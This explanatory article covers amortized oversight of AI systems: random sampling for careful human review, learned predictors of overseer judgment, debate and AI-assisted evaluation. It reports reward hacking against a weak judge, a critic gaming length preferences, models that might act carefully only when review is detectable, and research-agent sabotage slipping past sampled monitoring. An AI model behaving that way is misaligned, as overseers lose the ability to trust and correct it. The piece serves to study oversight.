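# Amortizing Deliberated Human Judgment: Rare Sampling and Learned Prediction

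## Why careful judgments are scarce and how prediction stretches them

Amortizing human judgment is a way to supervise AI systems that make more decisions than people can check. People evaluate a small sample of the decisions slowly and carefully, and a machine-learning model learns from those evaluations to predict how the same people would have judged the rest. The method belongs to scalable oversight, a field that seeks ways to assess the actions of AI systems that work too fast, or know too much, for people to check unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the basic idea in a series of essays beginning in 2014.

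The overseer is the person or group who, with or without AI help, supplies the careful evaluations that the system should follow. A deliberated judgment, or slow judgment, is one the overseer reaches after extended thought, research, discussion or AI assistance. A fast judgment takes seconds or a few minutes and involves no research.

### What full review would cost

If a system makes 10 million decisions a day and a careful evaluation of one takes two hours, evaluating them all would take 20 million person-hours a day, or 2.5 million people working eight-hour days. Evaluating 0.001% of them, or 100 decisions, would take 200 person-hours a day, or 25 people. The sampling rate is the share of decisions that receive a deliberated judgment, and depth is the time, research and assistance that go into each evaluation.

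Two hours is a moderate figure. Expert graders for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares AI models with professionals on tasks from the professionals' own occupations, took more than an hour on average for each comparison of finished work. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) describe a video lecture whose errors come to light only after five hours of fact-checking. They note that collecting millions of such evaluations is infeasible.

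Fast judgments take less work than careful ones, but at 30 seconds each, 10 million a day would still take about 83,000 hours, the daily work of more than 10,000 people. They also miss problems. A lecture can look useful at first glance but be full of mistakes, and a recommendation system that follows clicks and likes will keep recommending it. A student who needs the lecture for a thesis would rather have the opinion of someone who tracked down its sources.

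People could understand any one of these decisions if they investigated it for long enough, but there are too many to investigate. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks this is the more central case for oversight, and complains that discussions dwell instead on AI systems whose actions no human could ever evaluate. An overseer can settle any one decision in two hours, but a budget of 200 hours a day, spread evenly over 10 million decisions, leaves 0.07 seconds for each. Prediction helps with this shortage of hours, but not with decisions that the overseer would misjudge however long they spent, because the model learns only from the overseer's evaluations.

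### The scheme, step by step

Christiano described the procedure in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* (Arbital is a website that hosts copies of his essays), and his illustrative sampling rate was the same 0.001%. Applied to the example, it runs like this:

1. The system makes its decisions and acts on them at once, without waiting for anyone.
2. A random draw picks out a few of those decisions, on average 100 a day.
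3. The overseer receives the context of each, spends two hours on it and records a rating.
4. A fast model, the predictor, learns from these ratings to output what the overseer would have judged.
5. The predictor's output stands in for the overseer on the other 9,999,900 decisions, and the system uses it when choosing what to do.

The cycle then repeats with new decisions. The overseer's rating can arrive long after the system has acted, because it is used to improve later predictions. This lets a person spend an afternoon on a choice that took the machine a second. Christiano remarks that there is enough time for the overseer to be a whole democracy. But a rating that arrives after the system has acted cannot stop a bad decision among the 100, so only the predictor could.

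The system therefore depends heavily on the predictor, and Christiano concedes that nothing guarantees a good enough one for every domain. If the predictor is strong, he argues, any failure happens either because it predicted the overseer's judgment incorrectly or because the overseer would have made the same mistake when judging the case directly.

### Supervised learning, reward models and distillation

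The fourth step is ordinary supervised learning. The trainer collects examples, each consisting of an input and its right answer, called a label. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. An algorithm shifts these values to bring the model's answers closer to the labels, and after many rounds the model also gives usable answers to inputs outside the training set. Labeling a photograph for a model that recognizes cats takes a person about a second. Here each label takes two hours, and at 100 labels a day the overseer would need 27 years to produce a million.

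A predictor whose scores serve to train another model is a reward model. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a number for each (the reward) and shifts toward whatever earned more. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used one to teach simulated robots and game-playing agents without writing down a formula for good behavior. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. The reward model assigned every clip a total score R and treated the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

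$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Two clips with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If clip A scores one point higher, it has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Supervised learning adjusted the scores to make the contractors' recorded choices as probable as possible, while the agent trained in parallel on the scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers wrote that rewarding every action by hand would have been "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

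Those contractors took three to five seconds per judgment, so the 700 comparisons behind each simulated robotics task took under an hour. With two-hour evaluations, the same 700 labels would take 1,400 hours. The learning method could stay the same, but each label would take more than a thousand times as long, and collecting thousands of them would become a serious expense.

Distillation is a broader term for training a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower process. The slower process can be a person with time to do research, a panel of specialists, or a larger AI model. Distillation is also one of the two steps in iterated amplification, which alternates between strengthening the overseer with copies of the latest model and distilling the result.

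In accounting, to amortize a cost is to spread it over time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) applies the word to methods that learn to predict the solutions of problems that a system would otherwise solve from scratch each time. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example from drug design. During training, its model needed about 50,000 calls to a computationally demanding evaluator, such as a docking simulation, and it needed none afterwards. Competing methods run a new search, with new evaluator calls, for every molecular scaffold. Counting training, the model had used fewer calls in total than one of these methods after about 100 scaffolds, and fewer than another after about 150.

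An AI system that learns from feedback changes as it learns and begins to produce kinds of answers that nobody has rated yet, so the 200 hours in the example are needed every day. Christiano makes the point about new kinds of answers in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, where he names the expense of human ratings as an obstacle to supervising AI systems and proposes training an evaluator to predict them.

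*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) deals with this by returning to the expert at intervals. One small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. An expert scored a sample of the outputs and wrote detailed feedback on each one. A reward model learned to reproduce the expert's grading, and the writing model trained against the reward model. The expert graded fresh outputs every few hundred training steps.

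Ye and Benton compared their results with a run in which the expert scored every training output, which took on the order of 100,000 evaluations. Haiku 4.5 achieved the same improvement with a tenth as many. Qwen3-8B needed about a third as many for the full improvement and as little as a twentieth for 80% of it. At two hours per evaluation, cutting 100,000 to 10,000 would save 180,000 person-hours. But the expert in these experiments was itself an AI model, a larger Claude, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The figures show how few evaluations a small model needs to learn a larger model's grading, and human specialists' grading may be harder to learn.

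### Approval-directed agents

The idea of acting on predicted evaluations goes back to a 2014 essay by Christiano, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He wanted an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their expected effect on some objective and can do serious harm if the designers specify the objective wrongly. An approval-directed agent estimates the rating that its overseer, whom Christiano calls Hugh, would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Hugh has a few hours to rate how good the action is from 0 to 1.

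Hugh's deliberation is mostly hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once and, as Christiano pictures it, still have free time. The imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He can also consider details no real supervisor would bother with, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next.

The agent can still make mistakes. It takes an action only if the action looks good both to it and to Hugh, so whichever of them has the weaker judgment limits how well it acts. A chess agent of this kind plays the moves that Hugh believes are good, which may not be the best moves. Hugh judges better when he deliberates longer, which is why the agent predicts his slow judgment even though his first reaction would be far easier to collect.

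An agent that maximizes its expected rating can take too much risk if Hugh's ratings don't reflect how bad a disaster is. Suppose it must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh punish disasters heavily and excess caution lightly. For example, if Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for staying put, the agent stays put. Alternatively, Hugh can rate the action by what the agent could have known.

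Christiano settled on giving Hugh a few hours to think, partly because much longer reflection might change a person's priorities in ways that are hard to foresee. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides on research with Ought, a nonprofit lab, used five days as the example.

An agent like this needs to predict approval at every step but needs an actual rating only sometimes. In the variant that learns from examples, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted approval, records what happens and moves on. Hugh may rate any earlier action, and the agent updates its predictions when he does. If the system in the example weighed ten options for each decision, it would need 100 million predictions a day, compared with 100 real evaluations.

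Christiano allows that a sufficiently capable predictor might need no real evaluations, because it could work out what a person would say from everything else it knows about people. A weaker predictor needs data. In a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he argues that if a system relies on supervised learning, somebody has to actually carry out the reflection, since only a judgment that a person has made can serve as a label. Reflecting "at length" can then mean only as much reflection as is practical, perhaps a week of work with AI assistants. Christiano leaves open whether that is enough to inform the overseer properly.

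### How much survives, and how to spend the hours

The value of this method therefore depends on how much of the benefit of an overseer's two-hour evaluation carries over to a model that answers in a fraction of a second. Suppose two-hour evaluations are right 80% of the time and 30-second ones 60%. A predictor that learned from the two-hour evaluations and is right 70% of the time has kept half of the advantage, and that share is its retained gain. If the retained gain is close to zero, quick evaluations would have worked about as well. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. However, agreement with experts is only a proxy for being right, and the comparison doesn't measure how much of the benefit of an expert's hour of work the grader retained.

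The same 200 hours could be spent on 100 two-hour evaluations, 400 half-hour ones or 24,000 judgments of 30 seconds each. The predictor gets more cases to learn from if the evaluations are short, but better answers to copy if they are long. Shlegeris suspects that if larger models learn more from each label, the best way to train them may be to buy far fewer labels than developers do today and pay much more for each.

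## What a longer or AI-assisted evaluation adds

A two-hour evaluation is worth doing only if its verdict is better than the one the overseer would have given in 30 seconds. More time lets the overseer catch slips and question a first impression, and research supplies facts they lacked. Discussion with other people should correct for one person's blind spots. AI help, usually a critique from one model or a debate between two, should expose errors the overseer would have missed alone.

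### Time and facts

Even a second or two of extra time helps, though the gain soon levels off. In *Pause before action*, people who could answer immediately got 67% of difficult questions right. A one-second wait raised that to 75%, and a 2.5-second wait to 77.5%, which was too close to 75% to count as a further improvement. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, people in a deliberate mode took 9.2 seconds per choice instead of 5.6 and chose correctly 91% of the time instead of 87%.

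These results are a poor guide to two-hour evaluations, because an overseer with two hours can do more than think. Participants in *Deliberation in Guesstimation* gave a gut-feeling estimate and then worked on the question aloud. They benefited mostly from looking things up. One estimated that Dhaka had 10,000 smartphone users, found out that millions of people live there, and raised the figure. Others ran out of approaches and made a second gut estimate, slightly better informed than the first.

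### AI help for human evaluators

An AI model can find facts that an evaluator lacks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of AI help with no help. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The comparison centers on 280 hard sentences, on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

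Unaided people were right 67.3% of the time. Web searches and quotations chosen by the fact-checker raised this to 73.3%. When the screen also showed the AI's reasoning and its verdict, the overall gain was no longer statistically detectable. Compared with unaided raters, those who saw all of this did much better on sentences the AI had judged correctly (about 85% against 71%) and significantly worse on those it had got wrong. The quotations alone improved accuracy on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not reduce it on the others.

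Jain and colleagues offered some unaided raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they were accurate enough. The bonus slowed raters down, but accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. The bonus seemed to help more on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61% to 67%.

Practice improved accuracy more than the quotations did. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the hard sentences was 74.1%, slightly higher than beginners had reached with the quotations. The quotations no longer helped, and the full display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An overseer who hires experienced evaluators may therefore gain little from assistance that helped novices.

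Doctors may have the opposite problem and trust the AI too little. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Half of the physicians used GPT-4, and half used only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that physicians dismissed correct suggestions or used the model badly, but tested neither explanation.

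*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports another trial, in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on patient-management questions by 6.5 percentage points. Physicians using it also spent about two minutes longer per case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

*Confirmation bias: a challenge for scalable oversight* reports more discouraging results. In two experiments, evaluators knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the simple forms of assistance gave no overall benefit. A reanalysis of earlier, more positive work found that part of its success came from human evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

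### Critiques and debates

An AI adviser that argues for one answer can talk an overseer into a mistake. In a debate, two models instead defend opposing answers, and a human or AI judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge doesn't need to solve the problem, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In theory this can save the judge nearly all the work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (binary digits) a judge must read. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with a million steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob either accepts the calculation or names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, which takes about 20 bits, then Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. That comes to 23 bits. If Alice has cheated anywhere, Bob can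 point to the place, and if she hasn't, his accusation fails when the judge checks it. For a calculation of *s* steps the judge reads at most

$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits. The proof assumes debaters who never miss an error and a judge who can check a single step perfectly. An argument about whether a lecture is useful doesn't come apart into steps like that.

People do gain from debate in practice, though by less. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 participants to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, assigned to argue for either the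 true or the false statement, accuracy changed little (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Because 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, the debates mostly undid misconceptions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found the same contrast on claims about COVID-19, where debate improved human accuracy by 6.9 points and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

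Overseers may want an AI judge instead, since it can label far more cases. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps such a judge produce better training labels. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic task and argued for its solution. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

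Three of the five pairs of models gained 7 to 16 points from the critic, and the other two gained nothing. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's false approvals (accepting a wrong solution) fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections hardly changed. False approvals are the better error to remove because a predictor learns from them that flawed work is good, whereas false rejections only withhold credit from good work.

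The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one unsuccessful critic–judge pair. The judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic but only 16–31% of those reached with one, because it had started summarizing the critique instead of testing the solution. Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict, which was the same after the opening statements as after the full debate in 94–99% of cases. For labeling, one independent critique seems to provide most of the benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers.

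An accurate judge may become less accurate once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker, unchanging judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

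But in early runs the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every debate. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this, but it also cut explanations that might have helped.

### Several evaluators instead of one

Most of the measured benefit of group judgment comes from pooling members' verdicts rather than from discussion. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, some participants discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Weighting votes by each person's confidence, without discussion, gave 65.3%. Jain and colleagues got a larger gain from simple majority voting. On their hard sentences, accuracy was 75.1% for individuals who saw the AI's quotations and 84.5% for the majority.

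AI juries show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, looked for faulty steps in 200 long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each copy first listed faults independently, and then the copies debated the lists under a moderator that saw only the discussion. The score, balanced F1, is high only if a judge flags the faulty steps and does not flag the sound ones.

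| Judge | Balanced F1 | Tokens, relative to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one pass | 73.7 | 1 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, lists merged in one further pass | 80.3 | 3.4 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, full discussion | 82.3 | 7.6 |

The jury scored 13 points higher than its best single copy, which scored 69.3. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone. The 7.6-fold figure compares different models, and gpt-oss-120b is cheap enough that the jury cost about a sixth as much as Opus. Comparing the two jury rows shows the effect of discussion more clearly, since it used more than twice the tokens and added two points. Across six juries, accepting every fault that any juror had listed gave most of the benefit, and discussion beat that rule in only four.

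Forecasting gave a weaker result. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 questions from a forecasting tournament to groups of three models, which made forecasts, read one another's reasoning and revised. They measured log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecast gives less probability to what happened. For a group made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, all with the same information, log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. Groups of three identical models did not improve. The p-value for the 4% improvement was 0.017, but Schneider and Schramm tested four set-ups without adjusting for that. The simplest adjustment would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which this result misses.

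Identical models gained a lot in one study and nothing in the other, probably because the tasks differed. A juror that overlooked a faulty step can go back and check it once another juror has pointed it out. A forecaster that reads a copy's reasoning about a future event has little to check, and may conform. Carro and colleagues saw conformity in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which they had prompted with false beliefs. Judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

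### Accuracy and endorsement

Most of these experiments measure quality by accuracy against an answer key, but many of the decisions an overseer evaluates don't have one. Whether a condolence letter has the right tone, or which of two worthwhile projects deserves the money, depends on what the overseer would endorse on reflection.

A person's first reaction can differ from what they prefer. Someone may like the letter at a glance and wince on the third reading. Jain and colleagues write that on human preferences humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI systems, but that applies to what a person prefers, not to their first reaction. A slower judgment is the nearest thing to a check on a fast one.

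Nothing similar checks the slow judgment. A developer with an answer key can increase depth until accuracy stops rising, but without one, the only way to grade a two-hour judgment is to compare it with a ten-hour one, which assumes that longer is better. People do seem to believe this. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found a consistent preference for deliberation across nine studies, but approval of the method isn't evidence that it improved a particular verdict. It would be more informative to show overseers their own quick and slow verdicts some weeks later and ask which they stand by.

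Many evaluations involve both accuracy and endorsement. A lecture's rating, for example, may depend on whether its claims are true, which is a question of accuracy, and whether it is worth a student's time, which is partly a question of endorsement. AI help is safer for judging accuracy. Jain and colleagues could tell that the AI's verdicts misled their raters only because they knew which sentences were accurate. If an AI misled raters on a question of taste or priorities, their new opinion would look like the result of careful thought.

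### A few hours or a very long time

More reflection does not always produce a better judgment. Christiano worried that someone who thought for centuries, or found themselves inside a thought experiment, might stop caring much about the real world or become convinced that they live in a simulation. An AI system that correctly predicted this person's judgments would then act on views that its builders would find bizarre.

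His answer is to limit the evaluation to a few hours, perhaps spent at a desk under completely normal conditions. This leaves little room for lines of thought that nobody anticipated, and it makes the person's view easier to predict. Developers can later move to more powerful overseers in small steps, with better assistants helping at each step.

This holds up fairly well for a person working alone. Five hours of checking a lecture's sources can turn a good rating into a bad one by adding facts, without changing what the checker wants from a lecture. Some questions need more than the few hours the limit allows, but a developer can see that drawback and decide whether to accept it.

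AI assistance weakens the answer, because the number of hours is no longer a good measure of how far a judgment can move. The debates that Carro and colleagues used took only a few minutes to read, at 600 words or fewer, and at least one judge in six changed sides. Jain and colleagues' raters saw the AI's explanation and verdict for a matter of minutes, and they became worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Nobody has shown that a few hours of such exposure would change a person's priorities. But the few-hours limit was meant to make this unlikely, and it can't do that if the person spends those hours with a very persuasive model. Christiano's phrase about normal conditions therefore matters more here than the number of hours, and an assistant that only fetches evidence is much closer to normal conditions than one that argues.

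The small steps are also less reassuring than they sound. If each new overseer reversed 2% of the previous one's verdicts, and no later change undid an earlier one, 30 steps would reverse 60% of the original verdicts, even though no single step would look alarming.

As a simple safeguard, overseers could write down the facts that changed their minds during a long evaluation and give those facts, without the arguments, to a colleague who hasn't seen the case. If the colleague reaches the same verdict in a few minutes, the facts were probably enough to explain the change. If not, the long session may have produced an insight or a drift in priorities, and someone should find out which before the verdict becomes a training label.

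## Choosing which decisions get a careful evaluation

Only 100 of the day's 10 million decisions can have a two-hour evaluation, and Christiano proposed choosing them at random. His essay on the counterfactual loop, hosted on Arbital, starts from three familiar arrangements. A fully autonomous system runs without human supervision. With a human in the loop, the system does what a person tells it to do. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and may override it. He adds a fourth, the human in the counterfactual loop, where the system does what it thinks a person would have told it to do and very occasionally asks one.

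### The coin

Each time the system needs feedback, a random draw sends the decision to the overseer with probability 0.001%. Whether or not the decision is sent, the system acts on its prediction of what the overseer would say if consulted.

A program that buys assets can make bad purchases if it follows a rule such as "buy whatever will probably cost more tomorrow." The asset may be frozen, or buying it may cause legal trouble, and nobody can list every exception in advance. The overseer would object to such purchases on seeing them, so the program can avoid them by predicting the overseer's verdict well.

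A deeper evaluation slows the machine down in the ordinary loop, where it can't act until a person answers. The counterfactual loop never waits for the answer, so a deeper evaluation only takes more of the overseer's time.

Acting on the prediction also keeps the judged decisions typical of the rest. If the system waited for the overseer whenever the coin landed heads, the overseer would make those decisions, and judging them would not show how well the predictor handles the others.

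While it waits for a rating, the predictor can keep repeating a mistake. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) measures the harm from delay as regret, which is how far a learner's total result falls short of that of the best fixed strategy. Delay adds to regret when the cases come from a stable random source, and multiplies it when an opponent may choose them. A few days' wait should therefore matter little for rating lectures, but much more for catching fraudsters who change their methods as soon as one stops working.

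### What a random draw guarantees

Developers usually collect and label training data, train a model and then deploy it. The data may go out of date or contain a pattern that doesn't hold after deployment. For example, if all the good lectures in the training set came from one university, the predictor may have learned to recognize that university's logo. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes labeling a random subset of the decisions the system makes in deployment and continuing to train on them while the system runs.

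The guarantee has three conditions. The draw must be random, it must come after the system has made its decision, and the learner must be unable to predict it. Every decision *x* then has the same chance *r* of a careful evaluation, whatever it is about, and so

$$P(x \mid \text{judged}) = \frac{P(\text{judged} \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(\text{judged})} = \frac{r\,P(x)}{r} = P(x)$$

The judged decisions come from the same distribution as all the others, so a predictor that does well on them also does well on the rest, apart from sampling error.

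Christiano thinks the strict version is more than most systems need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to use a cryptographic random number generator to pick training cases. The conditions are still easy to break by accident. If overseers sample only from decisions made during office hours, decisions made at night will never be reviewed. If the system selects a decision for review before the model makes it, and then fetches extra context for the overseer, that context reveals the selection, and the model could learn to be careful only when the context is present.

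The predictor's output should not influence the judgment either. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) addresses this problem for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. If everyone trusts an oracle and it predicts that a share price will collapse, people sell and the price collapses. In the paper's design, a random event sometimes erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle is scored only in those cases. Nobody may then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

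Christiano's loop lacks this protection, since the system acts on its prediction in the judged cases too. An overseer who looks at the outcome therefore sees something the prediction helped to cause. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that connects the two schemes, requires labels that the prediction has not influenced, although the person labeling may see the same input as the predictor. In practice, the overseer would see the context at the time of the decision, but not the predicted rating or the outcome. The overseer would then lose the benefit of hindsight, which Christiano wanted his imagined overseer Hugh to have. Hiding the predicted rating is a much smaller loss, and the fact that an AI's verdict misled the raters is a good reason to do it.

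### How many judgments are enough

Suppose the overseer marks each judged decision as good or bad. Let *p* be the true share of bad decisions and $\hat p$ the share among the *n* that the overseer judged. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, set ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

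$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. At 100 a day, the overseers need about six months and 36,900 hours to make 18,400 judgments, whether the system makes 10 million decisions a day or a billion. At a billion, the sampling rate could fall from 0.001% to 0.00001% with no loss of precision.

However, an error of one percentage point is 100,000 of the 10 million daily decisions. If the true share of bad decisions is 0.1%, this estimate can't reliably distinguish it from zero or 1%. The inequality also has to hold in the worst case, a share near 50%, so its margin is wider than necessary when failures are rare. If none of the 18,400 judged decisions is bad, the true share is below about 0.016% with 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of judged decisions). That could still mean about 1,600 bad decisions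 a day. The figure is also an average over six months, during which the predictor has changed many times.

### Failures that nobody sees

The guarantee covers average behavior, not any particular failure. At a sampling rate *r*, about 1/*r* failures happen for each one a reviewer sees. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, the system in the example makes 10,000 bad decisions a day, and a reviewer sees about one every ten days, or one in 100,000. There is a 5% chance that a reviewer sees none of the 300,000 failures in a month. A failure that happens once a day would take 274 years, on average, to turn up in the sample. If the system did something terrible exactly once, the chance of it escaping review would be 99,999 in 100,000.

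*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) addresses the same gap between small samples and large deployments by forecasting. The severity of the worst cases in an evaluation set can often predict the severity of the worst cases in deployment, and the paper trains models to make this forecast more accurate. During training, it repeatedly splits the inputs at random into a small set that stands in for the evaluation and a large set that stands in for deployment, then measures the error of the small set's forecast. The trained models' worst failures were much easier to predict, with little or no loss of safety or performance on the main task. The forecast can still be wrong if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, and a sample of 100 a day will miss many rare kinds.

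How much this matters depends on whether later training can make up for the harm. A bad lecture recommendation wastes an hour of a student's time, and after a few ratings, the predictor stops making similar recommendations. But improving the predictor can't restore a company's records after the only copy is deleted.

Christiano makes the distinction precise in *low stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make to the outcome, and let *k* be the latency, the number of decisions that go by before the system has trained on a given one. Over *T* decisions, he wants a system whose total result is within

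$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of a perfectly aligned system's. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps running. The bound means something only if ρ*k*, the damage the system could do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. If retraining takes a day in the running example, *k* is 10 million, and ρ*k* is the damage from a day in which every decision went as badly as it could.

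A proof of this kind exists only for convex losses, which exclude neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The bound also assumes that training uses every decision. If it uses only a random fraction *r*, the standard argument gives √(*T*/*r*) instead of √*T*, because each rating has to stand in for 1/*r* decisions. At 0.001%, the bound is 316 times as large. The overall outcome can also be bad even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which people understand. More ratings from the same overseers would not stop that.

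*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what developers would need to do to keep stakes low. It sketches how they could argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe. The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection, which the developers reset after each run of perhaps 12 hours. A debate judged by a simulated human evaluates every action, and the developers retrain the agent on the results every *k* steps. The research paper that leaves the datacenter gets a more extensive check, and the developers use it only if it passes every one of several debates. The hope is that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows in one run.

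An error rate of this kind is an average, so it is the same whether ten bad actions are spread across 20 runs or all occur in one of them. Buhl and colleagues accept that two of their four main claims fail where a few errors can do great harm. These are the claims that training during deployment keeps the error rate down and that the setting tolerates the errors that remain.

An overseer should judge every irreversible decision before the system acts, instead of leaving it to random sampling. If 50 of the day's 10 million decisions were irreversible, judging them would take 100 of the 200 hours. A simple rule should pick out these decisions, such as one that selects every deletion and every payment above some sum, because a predictor that misjudges a decision may also misjudge whether anyone can reverse it.

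### Picking the doubtful cases

If decisions are drawn at random, most of the evaluation hours go to ones that were fine. In the example, 999 of every 1,000 evaluations confirm that nothing is wrong. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) analyzes this problem in a simplified model. A system can produce one good output or any of *K* bad ones, and before further training it produces a bad one with a small total probability ε. The true score is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the predictor (the "surrogate") gives every bad output a small bonus γ.

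The predictor's average error on random draws is small, 0.0015 if ε is 0.001 and γ is 0.5. Well-chosen evaluations can correct the predictor with on the order of *K* log *K* labels, while random ones need at least on the order of (*K*/ε) log *K*. With 100 bad outputs, and ignoring constants, that is about 460 labels against 460,000. This difference matters because optimizing a system for the predictor's score will push it toward the outputs that get the bonus.

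The usual method is to sample the cases in which the predictor is least certain, a form of active learning. This makes the sample unrepresentative. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) points out that a learner that doesn't correct for this may never find the best predictor, even with unlimited labels. The standard correction is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a case with a one-in-1,000 chance counts for 1,000 decisions.

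Suppose the predictor approves 10 million decisions in a day. It has doubts about 100,000 of them, of which 8,000 are bad, and is confident about the other 9.9 million, of which 2,000 are bad. If the overseers use 90 of their 100 daily evaluations on doubtful cases, about 7% of the decisions they evaluate will be bad, compared with 0.1% of all decisions. Weighting corrects this on average by counting each doubtful case as about 1,100 decisions and each confident one as 990,000. But the overseers will find a bad decision among the confident cases only about once every 495 days. Until then, their estimate will stay near 8,000 bad decisions a day, and on the day they find one it will jump by 990,000.

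| Doubtful / confident cases judged per day | Bad decisions found per day | Days between confident failures found | Typical error in the daily total of 10,000, after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 99 (random draw) | 0.1 | 50 | 3,200 |
| 17 / 83 | 1.4 | 60 | 1,700 |
| 50 / 50 | 4 | 99 | 2,000 |
| 90 / 10 | 7 | 495 | 4,500 |

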